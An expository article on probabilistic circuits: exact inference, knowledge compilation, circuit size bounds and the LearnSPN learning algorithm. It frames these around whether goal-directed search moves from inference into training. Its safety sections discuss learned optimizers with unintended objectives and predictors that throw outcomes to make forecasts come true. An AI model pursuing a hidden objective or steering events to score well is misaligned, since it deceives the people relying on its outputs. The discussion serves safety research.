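# Learning the structure of probabilistic circuits: does search move from inference into training?

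## Probabilistic circuits and the question of where their search takes place

A probabilistic circuit is a statistical model built from small probability distributions, weighted sums and products. It assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Unlike most such models, it also gives exact probabilities involving any subset of the variables, such as the probability of a disease given two symptoms when nobody has checked for the others. The number of arithmetic steps this takes depends only on the size of the circuit.

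The models now called probabilistic circuits existed before that name. In *Sum-product networks*, París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020) trace the best-known kind to a 2011 paper by Poon and Domingos, who modified Darwiche's earlier arithmetic circuits. In *Probabilistic Circuits*, Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) then brought these and many related models under one framework.

A circuit does not search while it answers such a question. But an algorithm usually found the circuit beforehand, by comparing many candidates and keeping the ones that scored well. This matters to people who want AI systems without hidden goals. They worry about systems that search for whatever scores highest on an internal objective, because that objective may be one nobody chose. A model that only adds and multiplies seems to avoid this problem, unless the search has just moved into training.

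### Sums, products and leaves

A circuit is a graph without loops, with three kinds of node. A leaf holds a probability distribution over one variable, or sometimes a few. A product node multiplies the values of its children. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's values, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The value at the top node, the root, is the probability the circuit gives to the input.

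Every node also has a scope, the set of variables that its distribution covers. A leaf's scope is its own variables, and any other node's scope is the union of its children's scopes. The two most important conditions on scopes are smoothness and decomposability. A circuit is smooth if all children of each sum node have the same scope, and decomposable if no two children of a product node share a variable.

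A circuit over two binary variables, X and Y, is enough to show the mechanism:

$$p(X,Y) = 0.6\,(X{:}0.9)(Y{:}0.8) + 0.4\,(X{:}0.2)(Y{:}0.3)$$

Each number after a colon is the probability that the variable equals 1. The circuit has one sum node, two product nodes and four leaves. Both products cover X and Y, so the sum is smooth. Each product multiplies a leaf for X by a leaf for Y, so it is decomposable.

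Computing the probability that Y = 1 given that X = 1 takes two passes from the leaves to the root. In the pass for X = 1 and Y = 1, the leaves for Y take their ordinary values. In the pass for X = 1 alone, they are all set to 1 because Y can take any value.

| Node | Pass for X = 1, Y = 1 | Pass for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left leaf for X | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left leaf for Y | 0.8 | 1 |
| Left product | 0.72 | 0.9 |
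| Right leaf for X | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right leaf for Y | 0.3 | 1 |
| Right product | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Root | 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.456 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 |

So P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.456 and P(X=1) = 0.62, which gives P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.456 / 0.62 ≈ 0.735. Without observing X, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Observing X = 1 raises this probability because the sum node makes X and Y dependent, even though they are independent within each product.

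Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, describes a second way to get the same answer, which shows that the learning happens in the weights of the sum node. Observing X = 1 changes the left branch's weight to 0.54/0.62, about 0.871, and the right branch's weight to the remaining 0.129. Averaging 0.8 and 0.3 with these weights gives 0.735 again. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with no trial and error.

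### Why one pass is enough

Marginalizing a variable means removing it from a question by adding up the probabilities over all its possible values. Adding them one by one is infeasible for large models. With 100 binary variables and a question about one of them, the sum has 2⁹⁹ terms, about 6 × 10²⁹.

A smooth and decomposable circuit avoids this because the addition can move down through the graph. At a sum node with weights θₖ and children Nₖ, the order of two additions makes no difference:

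$$\sum_z \sum_k \theta_k N_k(y,z) = \sum_k \theta_k \sum_z N_k(y,z)$$

At a product node whose children share no variables, the big sum breaks into separate smaller ones:

$$\sum_y \sum_z N(y)\,N'(z) = \Big(\sum_y N(y)\Big)\Big(\sum_z N'(z)\Big)$$

Repeating the two steps moves every sum down to the leaves. A leaf over a single variable sums to 1, so the table has a 1 wherever Y was left open. A leaf over several variables must have marginals that are easy to compute, as a Gaussian does. Each link in the graph then passes one number once, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of links.

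Decomposability and smoothness are both needed. A product of two leaves that both cover X is not decomposable. If each leaf gives probability 0.5 to either value, summing the product over the two values gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but a pass with both leaves set to 1 returns 1, which is too high. A sum node that averages a leaf for X and a leaf for Y with equal weights is not smooth. Its values over the four combinations add up to 2, but the pass again returns 1, which is too low. Decomposability is the more substantial requirement. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property", since a non-smooth circuit that represents a distribution has a smooth equivalent.

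Computing marginals is much harder for probabilistic models in general. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, recall that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Circuits do not overturn that result, since some distributions that other models describe compactly need an exponentially large circuit. Circuits have also fallen behind deep neural networks in accuracy. París and colleagues report that a sum-product network classified 84% of the CIFAR-10 image set correctly in 2012, one of the best scores of the time, and that deep neural networks had reached 99.3% by 2020.

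### Optimizers, and things that somebody optimized

Whether a circuit searches depends on what counts as searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that most of the AI safety literature starts from: a system is an optimizer if it searches internally over candidates, such as outputs or plans, and picks out those that do well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition concerns the algorithm inside the system, so good results alone are not enough. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no search because its designer has already done the searching.

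Machine learning can involve two optimizers. The first is the training algorithm, which searches for parameter settings that make a model score well. The resulting model is usually not an optimizer itself, but it could be. For example, a neural network might predict the results of several plans and output the most promising one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer; a plainer term is "learned optimizer".

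A problem with learned optimizers is that their objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent might earn reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" would earn the same reward during training, and the difference would show only when the agent met a blue door.

By this definition, the pass through a circuit is not an optimizer. The root in the example receives 0.72 and 0.06 and averages them rather than choosing between them, and nothing in the graph represents a goal. (Finding the single most probable setting of some variables, a MAP query, does require comparisons.) The algorithm that learned the circuit, however, normally is an optimizer.

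### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a related distinction. Direct optimization computes a good response for each new situation, the way a chess program explores a tree of moves before it plays one. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to good responses ahead of time, then applies it. It is called amortized because the computation spent on training is spread over every later use. Many real systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, used learned estimates to guide an explicit tree search.

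Amortization is common in Bayesian statistics, where the task is to find the posterior, the distribution over unknown quantities given the data. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes using a large amount of computation to train one network, after which a single forward pass replaces a long run of sampling or numerical optimization.

The answers are approximate, so hidden search could help improve them. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) defines the "amortization gap" as the difference between the best settings for a particular input and those the shared network produces. Some remedies refine the answer step by step for each input, which takes extra computation. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) adds that even the best network found in training can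 differ systematically from the true posterior. If refinement improves an answer when a programmer adds it from outside, training that rewards better answers may well favor weights that do some refinement inside the network. This last point is an inference, and the extent of any such refinement depends on what the architecture can compute.

The Conjecture essay raises the same possibility but doubts that it holds to any great extent in ordinary networks, because a forward pass has a fixed length, no loops, and no support for the branching that tree search requires. But it also cites language models that learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, perhaps by running something like an iterative algorithm internally.

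Chess gives firmer evidence that some look-ahead fits into a fixed number of layers. Jenner and colleagues studied the network of the program Leela Chess Zero and, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes their result, could read off the best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one side). They also selected puzzles that the network solved and that are hard to judge without considering future moves, then replaced its internal activity, one board square at a time, with activity from a corrupted input. This had a disproportionate effect on the output at squares where future moves would land. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that learned priors can override the look-ahead in the same kind of network. None of this shows a general-purpose search with its own objective, and these networks were trained on chess, where looking ahead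 is obviously useful. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a single pass cannot contain planning.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counters that a network approximating a hard posterior is always short of computation, so any extra task, such as working out a secret long-term plan, would make it less accurate elsewhere. This argument has some force against scheming that doesn't improve the network's answers, but much less against search that does, because the improvement makes up for the computation the search uses.

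Like an amortized network, a smooth and decomposable circuit requires most of its computation before a query arrives, but its answers to marginal and conditional queries are exact under its own distribution. More computation could not bring those answers closer to what the distribution implies, so there is no reason to train the circuit to search for better ones. The answers may still be wrong about the world if the distribution models it poorly.

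### Fitting records and steering the world

The training algorithm does search, using a score to compare candidate models. The usual score for circuits is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Suppose the data consist of two records, one with X and Y both 1 and one with both 0. The example circuit gives them probabilities 0.456 and 0.236, for an average log-likelihood of about −1.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A simpler model that treats X and Y as independent, but keeps the circuit's overall probabilities of 0.62 for X = 1 and 0.60 for Y = 1, averages about −1.44. A learner choosing between these two would keep the circuit because its score is higher.

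This is optimization in the full sense of the definition, but it maximizes agreement with two stored records, so the later effects of the circuit's answers cannot change its score. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their "Scientist AI" proposal on this kind of difference. They argue that a system can predict what agents will do and what actions will lead to without choosing its predictions to bring anything about. They want training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of a model's outputs on the world never affect how anyone adjusts or selects the model.

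LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the failure with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The footballer could do so by predicting a defeat and then throwing the match. An accuracy score would reward this because the footballer can influence the events being predicted. A circuit learner could easily end up in the same position. If a company deploys several circuits, measures their errors on later events that their forecasts helped to shape, and keeps the best one, it is selecting partly for influence, even though the scoring formula may not have changed.

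### The relocation argument

The argument against being reassured by probabilistic circuits starts from Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that performing consistently well at a task requires some minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, counting one bit each time a search halves the set of remaining candidates. Those bits can come from training or from the trained model as it runs.

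A toy model shows what decides between the two. Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each needing its own policy. Training has P bits to spend, and making a model that can apply x bits of search by itself uses up f(x) of them. What remains spreads over all N varieties, whereas the model's own search goes entirely into the case at hand. Each case therefore gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each bit of internal search takes a constant c bits from training, so that f(x) = cx, this equals P/N + x(1 − c/N). Internal search then helps when N is larger than c, so only sufficiently varied tasks favor learned optimizers over fixed rules.

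With only 20 binary variables, a probabilistic model can be given 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different marginal queries, because each query can fix a variable at 0, fix it at 1 or leave it open. A probabilistic circuit is nevertheless constructed so that it can answer these queries without any internal search.

Hubinger and colleagues do not apply their model to probabilistic circuits, but it is easy to extend. In its strongest form, the argument is that good answers take optimization, and since the circuit does none when the query arrives, training must have done all of it, before the queries were known. The space to search is vast. A single product node can split 20 variables into two groups in 524,287 ways, before any choice of weights. The learner moves through this space toward an explicit goal, so it meets the definition of an optimizer even though the circuit does not. On this view,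 calling circuits search-free ignores the search that produced them. Anyone who was worried about powerful goal-directed search still has reason to worry, because that search now happens in training and produces a finished artifact whose selection nobody may have watched closely.

The premise about the minimum looks weakest. Hubinger and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis about policies, and their toy model assumes that every variety of the task needs a different policy. That assumption is false for marginal queries, because all 3.5 billion use the same procedure. The procedure works because of the two identities about sums and products above, which no training run had to discover. A marginal is also a total, so even a slow algorithm for computing one adds up cases without searching for the best among them. A good part of the computation that a circuit saves at query time was therefore never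 goal-directed search. Training does involve search, but for a distribution that fits the data.

That reply does not dispose of the argument. Finding a good circuit can still take a great deal of search, and some queries leave searching to be done afterwards. How much of each there is varies between methods, so it makes sense to ask the same three questions of every method:

- What is searched: weights, graph structures, orderings of the variables, or nothing?
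- Against what score, and can the circuit's own effects on the world change that score?
- What search remains when a query arrives?

The figures in the two-variable circuit here were simply given, so there was no search and no score. If an algorithm had fitted the same weights to the two records, it would have searched over weights, using average log-likelihood on fixed data as the score. In both cases, answering marginal and conditional queries requires no further search. By contrast, a chess program that explores a tree before each move still searches when it is used, however much training went into it.

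## Compiling a known model into a circuit

Some circuits are built without learning. An engineer may already have a complete description of a distribution, such as a logical formula with probabilities attached, and need only a fast way to query it. In knowledge compilation, a program called a compiler translates that description into a circuit. The claim that search moves out of inference is most literally true here, because the circuit records a search that the compiler has already run.

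### Keeping the record of a search

A satisfiability solver is a program that takes a formula such as (A or B) and (not A or C), where each letter is true or false, and looks for one assignment of values that makes it true. The classic method, DPLL (named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), picks a variable, tries one value, simplifies the formula and repeats. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value. It stops when it finds the first assignment that works.

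An exhaustive version keeps going until it has covered every case. Branching on A leaves two:

- If A is true, the first clause holds and the second reduces to C. So C must be true, and B can be either.
- If A is false, the second clause holds and the first reduces to B. So B must be true, and C can be either.

Each branch has two satisfying assignments, so the formula has four. If the variables are independent with P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.6 and P(C) = 0.5, the formula is true with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

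Huang and Darwiche pointed out in *DPLL with a Trace* (2005) that if the program writes down its steps, the record is already a circuit. Each branching becomes a sum node, and the values fixed along a branch become leaves under a product node. For the example, the record is

$$a\,c\,(b+\bar b)\;+\;\bar a\,b\,(c+\bar c)$$

where a plain letter is the weight for "true" and a barred letter the weight for "false". Setting every letter to 1 counts the solutions: 2 + 2 = 4. Setting them to the probabilities gives 0.57. Changing b̄ to 0 then gives 0.09 + 0.42 = 0.51, the probability that the formula and B are both true, so P(B | formula) = 0.51 / 0.57 ≈ 0.895. None of these questions requires any new branching.

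The circuit is also deterministic, meaning that for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. A circuit recorded from a search always has this property, because a variable such as A cannot be both true and false. The two-variable circuit in the previous section is not deterministic, because both of its products give every input a positive probability. Determinism makes MAP queries easy. Replacing each sum with a maximum gives max(0.09, 0.21) = 0.21, the probability of the most likely satisfying assignment, which has A false and B true. C can take either value, since both are equally likely.

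### Splitting and caching

Plain branching over 20 variables can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, cases. Compilers use two techniques to avoid most of them.

One shortcut is to split the problem. After the compiler assigns values to a few variables, the remaining clauses often fall into groups that share no variables. The compiler can then handle each group separately and multiply the results. With two groups of ten variables, it considers at most 1,024 cases per group, or 2,048 in total, instead of about a million. The split becomes a product node in the circuit, which is decomposable because the groups share no variables.

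The other is caching. Different choices often leave the same simplified formula, and a compiler that stores its earlier results can link to the existing node rather than repeat the work. Suppose 20 workers must each take one of 20 jobs, with no job shared. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to do this. But if the compiler goes through the workers in order, the remaining problem depends only on which jobs are taken, and there are only 2²⁰ possible sets of taken jobs. Caching therefore makes the search feasible, with about a million stored results. The number of sets still grows exponentially, and with 60 workers and 60 jobs there would be about 10¹⁸.

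In *The Language of Search* (2007), Huang and Darwiche showed that each variant of the search produces its own class of circuits. For example, branching in a fixed order with caching produces ordered binary decision diagrams, which chip designers had long used to check hardware. Lower limits on circuit size therefore also limit how fast a search can be. A program needs at least one step for each node it writes down, so if every circuit of a certain class must be huge for some formula, every search that produces that class must be slow on it, however it picks its branches.

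### Compiling a Bayesian network

The same approach works for Bayesian networks, which describe a distribution by giving the probabilities of each variable's values for every setting of a few "parent" variables. A chain of 30 binary variables, where each variable's parent is the one before it, needs only 59 numbers, while a full table of the distribution would have over a billion entries.

Darwiche's *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2003) writes the distribution as a single "network polynomial". For a network in which A is the parent of B, this is

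$$f=\sum_{a,b}\lambda_a\,\lambda_b\,\theta_a\,\theta_{b|a}$$

The θs are the probabilities in the network's tables. Each λ is an indicator that equals 1 if its value is compatible with the evidence and 0 otherwise, and f is then the probability of the evidence. For the chain, f has over a billion terms, but most of them share factors, and factoring these out leaves a circuit with a few hundred operations. A second pass, from the root down to the leaves, computes derivatives. The derivative with respect to an indicator is the probability of that value together with the evidence on the other variables, so two passes are enough to update all 30 variables.

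Peharz describes probabilistic graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks, as often easy to write down but "hard to run", because exact inference can take time exponential in a network's tree-width. Tree-width is roughly the number of variables a method has to consider jointly. Chains are easy because their tree-width is 1, but a 30-by-30 grid has a tree-width of at least 30, and its intermediate tables would have over a billion entries. A compiler can sometimes do much better when the network's tables contain many zeros, because it can stop exploring a branch as soon as it reaches a zero.

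### A search without a preferred outcome

Exhaustive branching is search, but it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer poorly, since it never selects the candidates that score best. An ordinary satisfiability solver comes closer, because it looks for a satisfying assignment and stops when it finds one. The exhaustive version keeps every satisfying branch, however likely, and adds them up. If A meant that a pump fails, the compiler would treat the branch where it fails the same way as the branch where it works.

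The order of branching can make an enormous difference to the size of the circuit, so compilers use rules of thumb to choose orders that keep it small, and some compare several candidates. Finding the best structure is itself a hard search problem. Every order produces a circuit for the same distribution, so the choice affects how much computation an answer takes but not the answer. The score for this search is the number of nodes, which doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the answers. The relocation argument is therefore right that compilation moves search to an earlier stage, but very little of that search is directed at a goal.

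### Distributions with no small circuit

Compiling is worthwhile when one long search replaces many later ones. However, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that compilation can increase size exponentially, which may make the circuit too big to build or store. Computing a total such as the 0.57 above, a task known as weighted model counting, is #P-hard in general.

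A better compiler cannot always help, because some distributions have no small circuit. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (Martens and Medabalimi, 2014) proves this for the uniform distribution over spanning trees. Take n towns, with a possible road between every two of them and a binary variable for each road. A spanning tree is a set of roads that connects all the towns without forming a loop. Four towns have 16 spanning trees, and 20 towns have about 2.6 × 10²³. Any smooth and decomposable circuit for this distribution must grow exponentially with n, however many layers it has.

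Marginal queries about this distribution are easy. A nineteenth-century theorem expresses the number of spanning trees as the determinant of a matrix, which a computer can calculate quickly. But the determinant uses subtraction to cancel unwanted terms, and a circuit with only non-negative weights can't cancel anything. The circuit's exponential size comes from this restriction on its form, since the same queries can be answered quickly with determinants.

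Extra structural conditions can further increase the circuit's size. One common condition, structured decomposability, requires all product nodes to split the variables according to one fixed tree, called a vtree. Suppose 20 binary variables form ten pairs, and the two variables in each pair are always equal. If the vtree keeps the pairs together, the circuit can be a product of ten small sums. If the vtree's first split separates every pair, the circuit needs 1,024 products at the top, one for each setting of the ten variables on the left.

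Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, call this number the separation rank, which is the fewest product terms needed to express a function across a given split. They prove that decomposable circuits are strictly more expressive than structured-decomposable ones, but add that nobody yet knows how to optimize these less restricted circuits effectively.

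De Colnet and Mengel's *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (2021) compares many combinations of such conditions. For circuits with non-negative constants, it proves which combinations can require exponentially larger circuits than others, without relying on any unproved conjecture. It also considers circuits that use negative constants internally but never produce a negative result. These can be exponentially smaller in general, as the spanning trees suggest, but the paper shows that they have no such advantage if they must be deterministic.

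### Perfect matchings and VP ≠ VNP

Subtraction does not rescue every distribution. This follows from a theorem of November 2026, and the workers and jobs from earlier are enough to show why. An assignment of n workers to n jobs, one each, is called a perfect matching. Give each of the n! matchings the same probability, and let λᵢⱼ be the indicator for "worker i has job j". With the indicators for "worker i does not have job j" all set to 1, the network polynomial becomes

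$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_{i,\sigma(i)}=\frac{\mathrm{perm}(\lambda)}{n!}$$

where σ runs over the matchings. The sum is the permanent of the matrix of λs, which is the determinant without its minus signs. For a two-by-two matrix, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Setting some of the λs to 0 asks how likely a random matching is to avoid certain pairs. With three workers, each barred from a different job, two of the six matchings remain, so the answer is 1/3.

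Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as any counting problem in #P, even when every entry is 0 or 1. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) describes this as surprising because a fast algorithm can decide the corresponding yes-or-no question of whether any perfect matching exists. This bears on the relocation argument because the difficulty lies in counting all the matchings, which involves no preference among outcomes, rather than in the goal-directed task of finding one.

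Valiant also asked whether the permanent has a circuit of polynomial size, made of additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the two classes involved in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). VP contains families of polynomials, of moderate degree and with a moderate number of variables, that have polynomial-size circuits. These circuits may use negative constants, so they can subtract. VNP contains everything of the form

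$$f(x)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^m} g(x,e)$$

where g is in VP and m grows at most polynomially. This sum has the same form as marginalization. If VP and VNP were equal, a polynomial-size circuit could always replace that exponential sum.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that they are different, which the proof checker Lean had verified. It shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least

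$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

The Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. A polynomial nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n, and (log n)^{4/3} eventually exceeds k log n for any fixed k, so no polynomial is large enough. A few months earlier, OpenAI had proved a bound of order n² log log n for circuits without division, which is only slightly more than the n² entries of the matrix.

A much stronger bound already existed for ordinary probabilistic circuits, which do not subtract. Jerrum and Snir proved in 1982 that computing the permanent without subtraction takes at least n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) multiplications, about 10.5 million for n = 20. Caching worker by worker uses exactly that many, so no compiler could use fewer without subtraction. The new theorem also covers circuits that subtract, even those that are not decomposable. Any circuit that computes the network polynomial can answer marginal queries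 by setting indicators to 1, and for perfect matchings every such circuit must grow faster than any polynomial.

Even with the hidden constant set to 1, the theorem's new bound exceeds n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it concerns asymptotic growth more than any matrix someone might use. Computational Complexity also points out that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computation, so the result does not settle P versus NP. No one has proved that a program that manipulates individual bits can't compute the permanent quickly.

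### Settling for an approximation

All these bounds concern exact representation, but a small error might be acceptable if it allowed a small circuit. Leland and Choi study such approximations using f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. One of them is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

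Their main theorem is that approximating an arbitrary distribution to within a bounded f-divergence is NP-hard for any model that can compute marginals efficiently. To see why, suppose we add a new variable Y to any formula F and define a second formula that is true whenever Y = 1 and F holds, and in one other case, where Y = 0 and all the other variables are 1. Under the uniform distribution over the second formula's satisfying assignments, Y is certain to be 0 if F has no solution. If F has at least one solution, Y equals 1 with probability at least 1/2.

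An approximation within total variation distance 1/4 would have to give Y = 1 a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. Computing that one marginal would therefore tell us whether F has a solution, which is the standard NP-complete problem. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can produce such an approximation for every distribution. The same is true for any other model whose marginals are easy to compute. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how hard it is to approximate the distributions behind real data.

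Leland and Choi also prove that some distributions have small decomposable circuits, but that any circuit that is also deterministic must be exponentially large even to approximate them within a bounded error. An exhaustive branching search always produces a deterministic circuit, so no feasible search of that kind could produce a circuit that approximates these distributions within that error. Describing a circuit as a recorded search is therefore accurate for compilers but does not extend to all circuits.

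Even where a good approximation exists, it may fail on the questions that matter most. Suppose a disease affects 0.5% of patients. A circuit could get every probability conditional on the disease wrong and still be within a total variation distance of 0.005 from the true distribution, because cases with the disease make up only 0.5% of the total probability.

### Three ways to pay

Fast queries can therefore require a longer construction, a larger circuit or a worse approximation. Construction can be slow even if the final circuit is tiny. A formula with no solutions compiles to a single 0 node, but ordinary DPLL may need exponentially many branches to establish that no solution exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* discusses the 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026. These algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing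 assumption about how slow such searches must be. Faster solvers may shorten some constructions, but the size bounds for spanning trees and perfect matchings never depended on that hypothesis. In those cases the circuit itself is too big, and every query has to evaluate it.

Some methods leave part of the work until a query arrives. Marra and colleagues describe DPNL, which runs a DPLL-style search for each query and explores only the cases it needs. They also describe methods that tighten guaranteed upper and lower bounds until the user's time runs out. For permanents of matrices with non-negative entries, Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda showed in 2004 that random sampling can approximate the answer as closely as desired in polynomial time. These methods avoid building a giant circuit, but they give up single-pass inference.

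A compiler starts from the exact distribution, while algorithms that learn from data have only a sample and must approximate from the beginning. One such algorithm is LearnSPN, which builds a circuit by greedy splitting.

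## LearnSPN: building a circuit by greedy splitting

LearnSPN starts from a table of data, with one row per record and one column per variable, and splits it into smaller and smaller pieces until each is simple enough for a single leaf to model. It is greedy, so it makes whatever choice looks good at each step and never revisits it. Gens and Domingos introduced it in *Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* (2013). It is still a common starting point for learning circuits from tables, and *Soft Learning Probabilistic Circuits* (Ghandi, Quost and de Campos, 2024) calls it a "gold standard".

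### Cutting columns and rows

The algorithm is a single procedure that calls itself. Given a piece of the table, it works through these steps:

1. If the piece has only one column, fit a leaf to it. For a binary variable, this mostly means counting how often it equals 1.
2. If the piece has very few rows, treat its columns as independent and put one leaf for each under a product node.
3. Otherwise, test the columns for dependence. If they fall into groups that look independent of each other, create a product node with one child per group, and repeat the procedure on each group.
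4. If the columns do not separate, sort the rows into clusters of similar records. Create a sum node with one child per cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the rows, and repeat the procedure on each cluster.

The circuit is always decomposable because a column cut gives the children of a product node disjoint sets of variables. It is also always smooth, since a row cut leaves all children of a sum node with the same variables.

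Row cuts are useful because they can remove a dependence between variables. Fever and cough tend to occur together across all of a hospital's patients, but they may be nearly independent among patients with flu. Once clustering has separated those patients from the rest, a product node can model the two symptoms separately.

The original version tests pairs of variables with the G-test, which measures how far the observed counts are from those expected under independence. As París and colleagues describe it, the algorithm picks a variable at random, links it to the first variable that the test finds dependent on it, and repeats from that variable until it can add no more. The linked variables form a group. Two variables that don't directly depend on each other can be in the same group if a chain of other variables connects them.

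The original version clusters rows with hard expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between assigning each row to the cluster that gives it the highest probability and re-estimating each cluster's probabilities from its rows. Other versions follow the same outline but replace individual steps. SPFlow, an open-source library, uses k-means by default, which groups rows by distance. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SPN Learning and Inference* (2018) found that LearnSPN's circuits are just as accurate with k-means.

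### A local test that measures a global score

Suppose a table has 100 rows and two binary variables, with these counts:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40 | 10 |
| X = 1 | 10 | 40 |

Each variable equals 1 in half of the rows, so independence would put about 25 rows in each cell. With n for the observed counts and e for the expected ones, the G statistic is

$$G = 2\sum_{x,y} n_{xy}\ln\frac{n_{xy}}{e_{xy}} = 2\left(80\ln\frac{40}{25}+20\ln\frac{10}{25}\right)\approx 38.5$$

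If X and Y were independent, a value this large would come up by chance about once in two billion tables. The test therefore treats them as dependent, and LearnSPN moves on to clustering the rows. Suppose the clustering separates them by the value of X. In the notation used earlier, where the number after a colon is the probability that a variable equals 1, the resulting circuit is

$$p(X,Y) = 0.5\,(X{:}0)(Y{:}0.2) + 0.5\,(X{:}1)(Y{:}0.8)$$

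A model that treats X and Y as independent gives every row a probability of 0.25, for a total log-likelihood of 100 ln 0.25, or about −138.6 nats. The new circuit gives 0.4 to each of the 80 rows where X and Y agree and 0.1 to each of the other 20, for a total of about −119.4. The gain is 19.3 nats, which is half of G.

The circuit gives each cell a probability equal to its observed share of rows, while the independent model uses the expected share. Summing the log of their ratio over all 100 rows gives G/2. So although the G-test uses only two columns, it measures how much log-likelihood the learner could gain by modeling their dependence.

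### The threshold and the cluster penalty

The threshold of the G-test sets how strong the evidence for a dependence has to be. With counts of 30, 20, 20 and 30, G is about 4.0, and independent variables would produce a value at least that large about 4.5% of the time. LearnSPN would therefore keep X and Y together at a threshold of 0.05 but separate them at 0.01. Separating them lowers the training log-likelihood by 2.0 nats, but the pattern it ignores may be an accident of the sample.

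Tables with many columns need a stricter threshold. One standard dataset, made from BBC news articles, has 1,058 variables and therefore 559,153 pairs. If all the variables were independent, a threshold of 0.01 would still produce about 5,600 false links, enough to join nearly all the variables into one group. A threshold of 0.0001 would produce about 56. Ghandi and colleagues tried LearnSPN with thresholds of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The strictest worked best on all twelve datasets with 111 to 1,058 variables, and the loosest worked best on the two smallest datasets.

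The cluster penalty limits how many children a sum node gets. Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito, in *Simplifying, Regularizing and Strengthening Sum-Product Network Structure Learning*, describe it as an exponential prior. The algorithm subtracts λ × (number of clusters) × (number of variables) from the log-likelihood of a clustering. If λ is 0.6, an extra cluster has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.2 nats when there are two variables, and by more than 60 nats when there are a hundred. Without a penalty, the algorithm could keep adding clusters until each held a single row, and the circuit would do little more than memorize the table.

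### Accuracy and speed

*Learning the Structure of Sum-Product Networks* reports that the learned circuits usually matched graphical models in likelihood, and answered queries faster and more accurately. Rooshenas and Lowd (2014), in *Learning Sum-Product Networks with Direct and Indirect Variable Interactions*, later compared the same circuits with other models on 20 datasets, which have 16 to 1,556 binary variables and 1,600 to 291,326 training rows. One of these models came from WinMine, a program that learns Bayesian networks without trying to keep exact inference fast. WinMine's log-likelihood on unseen rows was significantly better than LearnSPN's on six datasets. LearnSPN's was never significantly better, though its average was higher on six other datasets. It is fair to call the two comparable overall, but the circuits clearly fit some datasets less well.

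The same paper introduced ID-SPN, which addresses a weakness of building everything from clusters. Consider a six-by-six grid of binary variables, where each directly influences its neighbors. To make the two sides of the grid independent, a sum node needs a cluster for each of the 2⁶ = 64 settings of the six variables between them. A clustering algorithm is very unlikely to find exactly those clusters, and each would leave only 1/64 of the data for the next stage. Learning the direct links between neighbors is much easier.

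ID-SPN therefore uses clusters only in the upper part of the circuit. Lower down, it can stop splitting and attach a circuit over many variables. A separate algorithm learns this attached circuit by searching for direct interactions between variables while penalizing the circuit's size. ID-SPN also adds a check to each step. It takes the leaf with the most data, builds a replacement from further product and sum nodes, and keeps the replacement only if the log-likelihood of the whole circuit on the training data increases.

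| Dataset | Variables | LearnSPN | WinMine | ID-SPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16 | −6.11 | −6.02 | −6.02 |
| Netflix | 100 | −57.33 | −57.03 | −56.36 |
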